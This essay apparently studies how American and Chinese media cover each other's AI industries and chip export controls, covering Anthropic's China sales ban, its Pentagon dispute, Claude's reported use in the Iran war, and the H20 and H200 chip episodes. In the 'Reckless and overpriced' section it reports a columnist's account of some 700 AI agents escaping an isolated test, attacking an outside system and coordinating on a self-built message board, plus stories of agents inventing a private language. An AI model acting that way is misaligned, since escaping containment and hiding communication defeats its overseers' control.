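Reuters, by contrast, covered the same event in a way that showed Republicans disagreeing about how to treat China. In its report, which The Jerusalem Post reprinted as *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen make their appeal hours after President Trump's return from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Reuters also reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage it without angering industry or Beijing. Bennett's indexing hypothesis predicts a wider range of views in the news when officials disagree like this. The range was still fairly narrow, since the disagreement was over how hard to push American companies away from Chinese models, and no one in the story argued that using them might be harmless.

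### Are the threat stories simply accurate?

An editor could answer much of this criticism by saying that the stories are true. Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony for the America First Policy Institute, and OpenAI had written to Congress. The Chinese army published its tenders, and Anysphere built its product on a Moonshot model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that tests AI systems, identified a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. Because the weights are public, someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A newspaper that played this down for the sake of balance would be failing its readers. Reporters also cannot be expected to include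 evidence that Chinese companies and ministries decline to publish.

This defence is right about much of the coverage. Most of the events in these stories probably happened roughly as reporters described them, and the capabilities of Chinese models are real whatever share of them came from distillation. The defence is weaker for claims that present these events as a national campaign: that the Chinese government directed the distillation, that stolen outputs explain China's progress, or that a particular hacking group worked for the state. American intelligence agencies may have good evidence for some of these claims, but the public has seen little of it, and headlines often omit qualifiers such as "Anthropic says" or "likely".

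Outlets that report accurately still choose which true stories to run. China's rules on AI safety, or a Chinese researcher's fear of losing control of an AI system, fit none of the five portrayals, so a reporter who wanted to write about them would have to persuade an editor without a congressional letter or a company's accusation. Stories about ordinary use of Chinese AI are hard to pitch for the same reason. Airbnb's Chinese-built assistant exchanged tens of thousands of messages a day with guests and hosts, and it became national news when two committees investigated it.

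## How Chinese outlets portray American AI companies

Chinese coverage of American AI companies relies heavily on American and British journalism. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Two days later Guancha, a nationalist commercial news site in Shanghai, covered the essay in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (roughly, "Brake or no brake on AI, they always bring up China"). The story draws on a CBS interview with Amodei, reports by CNBC and Reuters, a Reuters commentary and a Financial Times article by the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

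American AI companies publish reports on their own failures, their employees sign petitions, and the American press covers all of it. A Chinese editor can therefore produce a damning account of an American laboratory using only true facts from American sources, by choosing which facts to include and writing the headline. American reporters covering Chinese laboratories have no such supply of material.

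### What editors may publish

The most direct control on that choice is the propaganda directive, an order to editors about what to run or leave out. Outsiders know of these directives mainly through leaks. China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2019) published one from the US-China trade war that banned all websites from carrying news or commentary on the dispute and told them to close related forums at once. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese media told to toe party line on trade war coverage*, industry insiders described slightly looser rules, under which editors could publish comments from commerce and foreign ministry spokesmen but could not use foreign reports or change a headline. The two accounts may describe different outlets or different weeks. Both concern tariffs, so they don't show whether editors get similar orders about OpenAI or Anthropic.

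The state can also supply the text that outlets publish. Xinhua distributes official notices called *tonggao*, and Lingua Sinica's *Beijing Bristles* describes how one spread the foreign ministry's charge of "economic bullying" across Chinese media after President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps a list of outlets whose stories other sites may republish. According to China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese journalism, the list had 340 outlets in 2016, 1,358 in 2021 and 1,456 in August 2025. *Whitelist Wipeout*, by Lingua Sinica (2025), gives 1,459 for the 2025 total. Sites may not republish news from anyone else, including foreign media and public accounts on WeChat and Weibo, China's main messaging and microblogging services. China Media Project's *China updates rules on reposting news*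 (2021) explains that the aim is to control news at its source.

The regulator removed the business magazine Caixin from its news source list in 2021. In 2025 it dropped Sanlian Life Weekly, which had recently published investigations into flooding in Beijing and arrests across regional boundaries. Removal doesn't close an outlet, and Zheng reports in *China's expanded news source list 'signals tighter media control'* that observers said the effect on publishers like Caixin could be minor. A magazine with paying subscribers can survive without the big portals, though its stories then reach mostly those subscribers.

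Foreign reporting still reaches Chinese readers. Xinhua's newspaper Cankao Xiaoxi ("Reference News") consists largely of translated foreign articles, which gives editors an approved version to copy. Other outlets paraphrase foreign reports. Opinion pieces can also appear as user uploads. When the Phoenix news site carried a column about Amodei's essay, written by Hu Xijin, who edited the Global Times until 2021, it added a notice that a user had uploaded the text and Phoenix was only storing it. Evidently, either the rules allow paraphrase and posts from user accounts, or officials don't enforce them against articles they have no reason to dislike.

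Technology outlets such as 36Kr have even more freedom in how they cover American AI companies, because an article about what a new American model costs, or how well it writes code, seldom touches on a ministry's position. Jiqizhixin, another technology outlet, reports on research papers and new models for engineers and students.

Chinese outlets disagree somewhat even about political stories. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation in the same week that it fell out with the Pentagon. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, compares the Chinese responses. A column on the nationalist site Guancha accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, since it had trained its own models on data scraped from the internet without permission. 36Kr read the accusation as lobbying, an attempt to use the China threat to win a contract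 dispute. Another Guancha column presented Anthropic as fairly consistent, arguing that Amodei fears highly capable AI in anybody's hands and that the company had set limits for the US military as well as for Chinese companies.

Writers have less freedom when they discuss China's own politics. In September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post predicting that AI would lead either to communism or to the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, in which a few companies own almost everything. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates the passage. Liu cut short his description of communism, writing, "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". He then wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post was still online five days later.

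### Five versions of one essay

Many Chinese outlets wrote about Amodei's essay within three or four days, so it is a good test of how much they differ. According to Guancha's summary, he wanted companies to accept outside safety assessments, leading companies in democracies to agree on common standards, and governments with different political systems to eventually coordinate. He also wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. To protect that lead, he asked for tighter restrictions on chips, distillation and access to model weights.

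Beijing Daily, the newspaper of Beijing's party committee, responded the next day with *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), or "Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports a Global Times editorial that used nearly the same phrase, "Cold War playbook". The similar wording could come from an instruction, or one editor may have borrowed it from another.

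Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), written for foreign readers, quoted an expert who called Amodei's claims "hostile" and "groundless". China Daily said Amodei wrote the essay "to blunt China's AI advance", according to *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry also commented.

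In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the AI slowdown into a cage for China's AI"; Hu, 2026), Hu Xijin wrote that he respected the Chinese technologists who took Amodei's appeal for an AI slowdown at face value. He believed Amodei did want to remove the danger, but thought Amodei was also trying to constrain China's AI development.

| Text | Main readers | Why Amodei wrote the essay |
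|---|---|---|
| Beijing Daily | Chinese | To contain China |
| Guancha | Chinese | He fears losing control of AI and also losing the lead to China |
| Hu | Chinese | To remove a real danger and to hold China back |
| Global Times, in English | Foreign | Commercial interest |
| China Daily | Foreign | To blunt China's advance |

Two of the three texts for Chinese readers present Amodei as partly sincere, while the two for foreigners emphasise self-interest. Five texts are too few to establish a pattern, and Beijing Daily's Chinese text was as harsh as either English one. A plausible reason for the difference is that the English-language outlets were trying to discredit proposals that foreign governments might adopt. Hu may have been more willing to credit Amodei because he was telling Chinese readers that American AI had gone wrong, which is more persuasive if the danger is real.

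### The standard to learn from

Even hostile articles use American AI as the standard for judging Chinese AI. Hu wrote that Chinese models had reached the level of the best closed American ones, or were "only three to six months" behind. He presented this as a Chinese triumph, and it is a considerable one given China's shortage of computing power.

Chinese commentators have also admired how American companies behave. Weijin Research, an independent Chinese analysis firm quoted by ChinaTalk, argued before the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had been a commercial advantage, especially with businesses and governments. Zhang writes that Chinese technologists until recently believed they shared both utopian hopes and business sense with their American counterparts.

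Official criticism often singles out individual companies, which leaves room for this admiration. In August 2026 the state portal China.com.cn published an opinion piece, *警惕个别美企为私利扰动全球AI合作* (Shen, 2026), whose title warns against "individual US companies" that disturb global AI cooperation for private gain. Anthropic is the usual target. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked a policy paper in which the company urged Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI.

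Hu drew the same distinction, remarking that even OpenAI's Sam Altman had not publicly attacked China's open-source models. But OpenAI had complained to a congressional committee in February about DeepSeek's "free-riding".

### Closed monopolists, and the 2025 ban

Anthropic became the usual target partly because it changed its terms of service. It already refused to serve companies based in China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025), it extended the ban to any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in excluded regions, including China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group would lose access even if every employee worked in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated.

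Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the block as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but Anthropic had already banned companies based there. Semafor also reported that an executive told the Financial Times that Anthropic wanted to curb Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology.

The first report from CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, was neutral in tone. It closely resembles a story by the French news agency AFP, published in Pakistan as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Both have almost the same sentence explaining that companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use Anthropic's services. AFP's opening sentence includes Anthropic's phrase "authoritarian regions", while CGTN's opening refers only to "national security risks". CGTN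 then calls the excluded places "unsupported regions", a term in the title of Anthropic's own announcement, which avoids the insult to China without introducing a factual error.

Developers had more practical concerns. 21CTO, a Chinese account for programmers, stressed in *Why Anthropic Is Banning Chinese-Controlled Companies from Its AI Services* that the ban took effect immediately and applied wherever a company operated.

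Anthropic's ban on Chinese firms mattered more in later coverage than it did that week. Chinese commentators could connect Anthropic's distillation accusations in February 2026 to an existing grievance. When the Pentagon then moved against Anthropic, they could enjoy the irony that a company which had excluded Chinese firms on security grounds was now being called a security risk itself. *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, quotes one outlet describing Anthropic as a leading promoter of the "China AI threat narrative".

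Chinese writers also used the distillation accusations to argue against closed models. Anthropic had said it could trace some of the traffic to particular researchers through their account data. A Guancha columnist replied that this made the company "the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI", since a firm that can identify its users can also watch and punish them. ChinaTalk objects that developers of open models also sell access through their own servers, where they can see just as much. The columnist's point holds only for users who download a model and run it themselves.

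Liu's post makes the broader complaint that a few companies will keep the best AI for a small minority. He argues that frontier AI should be open and cheap for everyone. The commercial outlets Huxiu and 36Kr covered his post sympathetically, as did the state-owned business outlet Yicai. His worry about the concentration of power is serious, though his employer offers the kind of open, cheap AI he argues for.

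Calling Anthropic "closed" is accurate, since it doesn't publish its models' weights. "Monopolist" fits less well, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, and by turning away customers on political grounds it gives up revenue a monopolist would normally want. Chinese writers have a stronger case when they object to a private company's power to decide who may use an important technology.

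### Arms of the US military

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused an order, which was hard to reconcile with the view that American laboratories serve the military. On 23 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company remove Claude's safeguards for military use. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the US government had previously applied to companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei.

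Chinese commentators mostly predicted that Anthropic would lose. The business site TMTPost wrote that there had never been a "neutral zone" in the development of artificial general intelligence. Other writers cited by the Atlantic Council argued that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself, because companies that describe their technology as vital to national security strengthen the state's claim to control it. The Paper, a state-affiliated news site, gave more attention to the split between Silicon Valley and Washington, noting that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

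Some of this commentary mirrors an American argument. US officials have long warned that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and Chinese analysts now ask how far anyone can trust American AI if Washington can demand access to it. The Atlantic Council, which is critical of Beijing, concedes that these analysts have found a real contradiction.

The two cases differ, however, because Anthropic refused publicly and sued. A Taiwanese forum user quoted by ChinaTalk asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell the Chinese army which uses of his model were off limits. Chinese official media allow some discussion of military AI in general. A year before the dispute, People's Daily published an essay by the professor Zhu Qichao on who should be liable when an AI weapon makes a mistake.

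### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

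One early strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Chinese outlets covered military AI early in the war. In *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* ("Deeply involved in the US-Iran conflict, is AI changing war?"), Chuanguan News, part of the party press in Sichuan, told domestic readers that the conflict was the first in which a large AI model had worked at the centre of military command. It presented this as a military development that Chinese readers ought to understand. Yang (2026) took a more diplomatic approach in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, written for China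 Daily's foreign readers. She cited Western reports that the US military had used Claude in its operations, and experts who wanted the international community to set red lines for AI in lethal weapons. Her article presented military AI as a danger created by Washington, with an international agreement as the remedy.

By September the American press was supplying much more damaging material. On 20 September the portal China.com reposted a Guancha story, *美军战争初期袭击伊朗女子学校致百余人死亡，被曝当时用了AI技术* (China.com, 2026). Its headline states that a US strike on an Iranian girls' school killed more than a hundred people and that the military had reportedly used AI. The story fairly summarizes Bloomberg's report of the previous day that US Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. It keeps the qualification that investigators had found a series of small errors rather than one disastrous decision.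 It also reports that the Pentagon had largely finished its inquiry months earlier without publishing it.

The story then turns to a CNN report unrelated to the school. According to CNN, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the intelligence report and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said it had almost started a war. The facts and the alarm in both stories came from American journalists, but Guancha put the stories together, connecting the deaths of Iranian children to a danger facing Chinese sailors.

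Chinese coverage sometimes portrayed American AI as a weapon in the hands of others. On 12 September, Phoenix TV's *美企称伊朗试图利用AI大模型攻击美国军舰，详情披露* (2026) relayed an Anthropic report saying that Iran had used American AI models against US Navy ships and that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to work on missile guidance. The Hong Kong broadcaster attributed the claims to Anthropic and noted that the company had not named the Yemeni group. It added no criticism, though much of the Chinese press was attacking Anthropic within days.

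AI was also a fairly small part of how Chinese media covered the war. *How China sees the Iran War*, an analysis of party media, commercial commentary and social media, found four main themes: American and Israeli lawlessness, doubt about a quick victory, the consequences for China and the strategic lessons for it. AI was not a separate theme, though it could come under the last. State television used AI to make propaganda about the war. The German broadcaster DW described one such video, from CCTV, in the style of a martial arts film with a crowned white eagle among its characters.

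### Reckless and overpriced

Hu made most of the case against American laboratories' safety record in a column published the day after Amodei's essay, *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (roughly, "The US tried hard to suffocate China and suddenly lost its own breath"; Hu, 2026). He described the incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test and attacked an outside system, exchanging some 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves. He compared American AI to a huge brain with a feeble body. It is expensive and clever, he wrote, but has too little useful work to do, so it gets bored and makes trouble. He argued that Chinese AI has factories, hospitals and plentiful electricity to grow into, so it develops in a healthier way.

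Hu got the incident from American disclosures, but the explanation is his own, and it is weak. The agents' coordinated attack does not show the growing self-awareness that he attributed to them. He also offered no evidence that a country's power supply or number of AI users affects whether its agents stay inside a test. If the cause is how developers train and contain agents, a Chinese laboratory with equally capable agents could have the same accident. In his second column, he mentioned stories of agents founding a religion and inventing a private language, though he acknowledged that not all of them had been officially confirmed. He also dismissed as nonsense the argument that open models are harder to control than closed ones because anyone can modify them.

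The idea that American AI is a bubble had less support in these articles. Guancha cited the Nobel laureate Stiglitz in a passage on the economic risks of the American boom. Hu focused more on physical limits than on share prices, arguing that American companies had piled up chips faster than the country could build power stations and that their models cost too much for ordinary businesses. These arguments are hard to reconcile with another Chinese nickname for Anthropic, "AI Thanos", after the Marvel villain who wipes out half of all life. It caught on in February 2026, when the company's product releases sent software shares tumbling. Investors in a bubble overestimate what a product can do, but the nickname implies that Anthropic's products can destroy whole industries.

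### How varied the Chinese debate is

Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2022), in *Contested Chinese dreams of AI?*, compared about 140,000 AI-related articles from People's Daily Online and WeChat, dated 2015 to 2018, to test whether Chinese discussion of AI outside official media departs from the official line. They expected WeChat writers to challenge official views.

The researchers combined close reading with topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates the probability that each article belongs to each topic. They then grouped related topics into frames and added up each article's probabilities within a frame. An article with a 0.5 probability of being about investment and 0.2 of being about startups would score 0.7 on an economic frame that contained both topics. To measure tone, they divided the number of positive words by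 the number of negative words plus one, to avoid dividing by zero. An article with 12 positive words and 3 negative ones would score 3.

WeChat was surprisingly similar to People's Daily Online. Companies and government agencies dominated on both, and most articles discussed AI's economic potential in very positive terms, with little critical debate. On People's Daily Online, the researchers found no prevalent topic about social or ethical problems. Censorship may explain part of this, but so may the number of companies that promote themselves on WeChat. The study is dated, since its sample ends four years before ChatGPT's release. It also covered AI in general, so it can't show how Chinese writers saw American laboratories.

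Later studies found more variety. Mao and Shi-Kupfer compared WeChat with Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, among people who recommended ways to govern AI, cultural elites on WeChat emphasised the role of government, while the general public on Zhihu emphasised people's own responsibility and had less trust in companies to regulate themselves. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Bei Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users responded with eight distinct emotions, satire prominent among them. A count of positive and negative words, like the one Zeng and colleagues used, can easily miss satire because it treats a sarcastic compliment as praise.

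Discussion of AI can be varied without being more favourable to American companies. Irene Zhang found that comments on Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive on Zhihu and on Xiaohongshu, a social network many Chinese technologists use. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". People who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample of engineers, but Zhang also describes a conversation that summer with a Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers and travels widely. When she explained that Amodei favours export controls because he believes democracies must lead in a technology this powerful, the man was baffled and asked whether that was really the only reason.

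## Chip export controls as reported on each side

The export controls that Amodei defends are US rules that restrict foreign sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology. AI companies train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, and many want chips from the American company Nvidia. The controls therefore limit how much AI work Chinese companies can do, unless they find such chips elsewhere or China makes its own.

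### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for Chinese customers, the H20. US policy has changed direction several times since:

- In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a special licence to sell H20s to China, which effectively stopped the sales. It backed down three months later, as Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.
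- In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell the more powerful H200 case by case. Newsday reported that a third party had to review the chips before export and that Nvidia had to ensure an adequate supply at home. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.
- In November 2026 the department turned to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the output of 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand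 and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to China. On 17 November the company's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had also stopped shipping China licensed chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200. She gave no reason, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

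### Two vocabularies

Reporters took much of their wording from the US and Chinese governments' statements about the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, presented the rule as a way to stop people circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS (2026) also called the hardware "super intelligence" chips, although companies use these processors for many kinds of computing. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

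The common terms for the controls and their effects carry different ideas of who is at fault and what ought to happen:

| Term | Who is to blame | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Whoever might use American chips against the United States | Restrict sales |
| Loophole | Officials who left a gap, and Chinese companies that use it | Write another rule |
| Smuggling, diversion | Smugglers and middlemen | Enforce the rules |
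| Chokehold (卡脖子) | The foreign power that can cut China off | Make the technology in China |
| Small yard, high fence (小院高墙) | Washington, which built the fence | Take it down |
| Containment | Washington, which wants to keep China weak | Resist |
| Self-reliance | Nobody directly, though foreign suppliers look unreliable | Buy Chinese |

American reporters use "loophole" loosely. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an AP story, reports that many lawmakers think the rules are full of loopholes, such as cloud computing, which lets Chinese companies rent American computing power. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, called it "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. But he also told Congress that the controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, in which case a company renting chips abroad wasn't breaking them. Technopolis News'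 *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) even uses the word for the licensed H200 sales. "Loophole" suggests an oversight, which makes it an odd word for sales that President Trump had announced and his administration had written rules for.

Smuggling chips is a crime, unlike renting access to them. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, involves both renting and suspected smuggling. Megaspeed supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that an American official had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and seen Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, a sign that someone might be about to move it.

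Hu retold this story for Chinese readers on 30 October and called it a smear. He argued that Megaspeed operated legally and that renting out computing power broke neither local law nor industry rules. This is a fair defence of renting, but it doesn't explain the boxes. Hu relied on Nvidia for that, citing its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had checked where every chip was. Hu also objected that the Commerce Department had no public record of the accusation. On 16 November the Commerce and Justice departments publicly confirmed that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, AP reported. Hu's objection therefore no longer holds, although an investigation is not a finding of guilt.

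Chinese officials and writers concede more with some terms than with others. "Chokehold", literally a grip on the neck, implies that someone else is responsible, but Chinese officials use it for technologies that China can't yet make for itself, so it also admits weakness. "Small yard, high fence" began as an American phrase, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used to promise strict controls on a small number of technologies. Chinese writers turned it into an accusation, and they can reasonably question whether the controls are still narrow when they cover data centres in Brazil.

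The charge of "containment" is hard to refute because it is about motive. On this view, Washington is holding China back if it bans a chip, and may be trying to keep China dependent if it permits the chip. Kelman described this habit of interpreting an enemy's friendly act as a tactic. The usual proposed answer is "self-reliance". China's 2015 industrial plan, "Made in China 2025", already called for more domestic chips, so it is only partly true that the controls forced self-reliance on China, as Chinese writers often suggest.

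Chinese outlets also differed in how much they told readers about the November rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) named the five countries and gave Washington's reason, a high risk of illegal diversion to China. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) summarized the rule in one sentence and devoted the rest to the commerce ministry's reply. The business paper National Business Daily printed the same reply in Chinese with no explanation, so readers of that page alone would see the claim that Washington had "abused export controls" but not which countries the rule covered or why Washington had issued it.

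China's foreign ministry complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington applies its laws outside its own territory. This description of the rule is accurate, since a Malaysian company that resells chips to another Malaysian company may need an American licence, even if it never dealt with Nvidia. The ministries' claim that the trade is "normal" is less well supported, because American investigators are trying to find out whether some of it was smuggling.

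### The H20 episode of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials began to call American chips a danger to China, much as American officials had called Chinese access to them a danger to the United States.

The episode began in May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require location verification for export-controlled AI chips, which would make smuggling easier to detect. In July the Trump administration lifted its ban on H20 sales, and Nvidia ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer in Taiwan, according to a Reuters report cited by Deutsche Welle's Chinese service.

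On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that lets an outsider watch or control it. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's notice. The regulator was concerned, according to the notice, because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature.

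Neither ground shows that the H20 had a backdoor. If anything, Cotton's bill suggests that the chips didn't yet have the functions he wanted, since he would have had less reason to demand functions that already existed. But the bill did give Chinese buyers a sensible reason to worry about future chips, because they would see a feature he intended to stop smuggling as a tracking device ordered by a foreign government.

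Nvidia replied the same day that its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A commentator writing under the People's Daily name then asked how anybody could trust Nvidia. Hsiao wrote in *China probes H20 backdoor*, published in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, that People's Daily had "issued a sharp warning". According to China Media Project, however, the newspaper never published any such criticism. The printed paper represents the views of the party's Central Committee, while the People's Daily group also runs websites and social media accounts that carry less authority. Foreign readers could easily have thought that the party leadership had criticised Nvidia when it hadn't.

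American coverage treated the summons with suspicion. Tang (2025) reports in the first sentence of an AP story that regulators summoned Nvidia, but the headline in Fortune, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, implies that they hauled in Huang himself. A week later, *China's Sudden 'Safety Concern' of Nvidia's Chips* (Raleigh, 2025), an opinion piece in the conservative Daily Signal, suggested that Beijing had other motives.

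Chinese experts presented the same event as routine. In CTILS's *Experts: China shows zero tolerance for chip backdoor risks in Nvidia probe* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said that summoning a company over security concerns was in line with international practice. He used the word "if" when discussing whether the chips really had backdoor risks, so the headline's "zero tolerance" suggests more certainty than he expressed.

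Writers in both countries suspected the other government of using security as a pretext, and later events partly supported both suspicions. In August 2026 Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s. It would probably not have done so if it were convinced that Nvidia's chips contained American spying tools, though it might have thought the risk acceptable in commercial data centres. Washington had agreed to sell China a much more powerful chip than the H20 in return for a 25 percent tariff, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such sales gravely endanger the United States.

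### Do the controls slow China?

Americans disagree about whether the controls work, and their newspapers cover the dispute well. Supporters want to preserve the American lead in AI by denying Chinese laboratories computing power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls give away a market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. On this view, Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can then spend the money on better chips.

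Huang has a stake in this. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule alone could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. But his argument doesn't depend on his motives, and Chinese chipmakers have done well. A machine-written summary attached to Caixin Global's *US eases restrictions on Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) describes several that gained market share because of the restrictions. Shares in one of them, Cambricon, rose more than 500 percent between September 2024 and January 2026.

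The trouble with this evidence is that Beijing was restricting Nvidia's sales too. Trump announced in late 2025 that he would allow H200 exports, and reporters then followed the chips for most of a year:

- In February 2026 an American enforcement official told Congress that none had been sold. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) adds that the official also promised a stronger effort against smuggling.
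- In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the controls, said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.
- In August the first deliveries arrived under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of the chips that Washington had approved for them outside the mainland.
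- In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. So for part of 2026, American officials were rushing to approve exports of the chips while Chinese officials blocked most of them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If he is right, Chinese leaders agree with Huang that Nvidia's sales would hold back China's chipmakers, and American controls alone can't explain those chipmakers' gains in 2026.

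I think the disagreement is about timing and about which controls people mean. A ban on chip sales deprives Chinese AI laboratories of computing power now, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers customers for years to come. Controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for those chipmakers to produce advanced chips. Someone could consistently support the equipment controls and oppose the chip ban. Reporters who ask only whether "the controls" are working are likely to miss this position.

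American officials have also quarrelled in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. The department's press release on the November rule then stated, unusually, that the rule had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump said of the two departments, "I understand both sides of it," AP reported.

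Chinese outlets follow these quarrels closely. Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later with the White House's help. China.com relayed a CBS report on the negotiations under a headline about Secretary of State Marco Rubio's anger. The day after Huang testified to the Senate on 3 December, NetEase carried *万字长文！黄仁勋12月3日美国参议院听证会实录！* (2026), an account of the hearing whose title describes it as a transcript of about ten thousand characters.

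### Chinese chips and Chinese buyers

A comparable argument within China would be between officials who want companies to buy Chinese chips and companies that still want Nvidia's. The disagreement is easier to see in their actions than in their statements. Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 by November, according to Reuters, while Beijing was restricting imports and the companies' need for computing power was growing.

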